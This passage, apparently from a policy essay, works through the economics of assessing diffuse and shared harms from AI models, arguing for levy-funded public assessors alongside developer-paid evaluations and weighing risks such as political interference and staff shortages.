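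The last row shows a diffuse harm, for which nobody can bring a successful claim. The liability law therefore has no effect, and the developer's share of the harm stays at 2%. Even with the cheaper test, the assessment would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least 2.4% of the harm. A government contract worth an extra $300,000 in profit would make it worthwhile to assess this harm, provided the contract required it.

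### Risks that many developers create together

Sometimes no combination of private incentives will produce an assessment. Suppose ten developers' models together reduce access to work. A joint study would cost $20 million and lead to changes that avoid $300 million of harm, a net gain to society of $280 million. If each developer causes a tenth of the harm and bears 2% of that share, the study would save it $600,000. All ten together would save only $6 million, so they would not pay for the study even if they cooperated perfectly. They would have to bear about 6.7% of the harm for the study to be worth its cost to them.

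Public funding makes sense because the public receives nearly all the benefit. A public body could also get legal powers to collect records from every company, and could follow workers for ten years, even as models were replaced. Governments already do something similar for security risks. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that national AI safety institutes have security information that frontier laboratories lack. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas. Governments also hold employment records, another kind of evidence that developers lack.

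One objection is that taxpayers should not have to pay to investigate damage that companies cause. A compulsory levy on developers would meet most of this objection, though companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If ten developers each invested $40 billion a year in general-purpose AI, a levy at Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05% would raise $200 million a year, and a tenth of that would pay for the study.

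Political interference is a more serious concern. The White House plan to remove misinformation and climate change from NIST's framework shows how easily a government can lose interest in a risk. Governments also use AI. California has launched an AI assistant for residents and given agencies access to Anthropic's Claude, so its officials might not welcome a study that criticised such tools. A minister can cut the budget of an assessor they dislike, much as a company can usually avoid hiring one again. An independent board, a duty to publish and funding that lasts longer than one parliament would reduce the danger but not remove it.

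Public assessors may also lack skilled staff, since AI companies can pay much more. CEPA warns that if every country set up its own system, developers could face overlapping tests with conflicting requirements. If developers expected the state to find problems, they might look less carefully themselves.

These are good reasons to limit what public money pays for. Developers should still pay for assessments of their own models, ideally through a pool that chooses the assessors. Public money could go mainly to questions that need evidence from many companies. Several institutions should receive grants, so that no single minister or director could end the work. A stress test of hiring software would be a sensible place to start, because researchers already know how to count the applicants every employer rejects.
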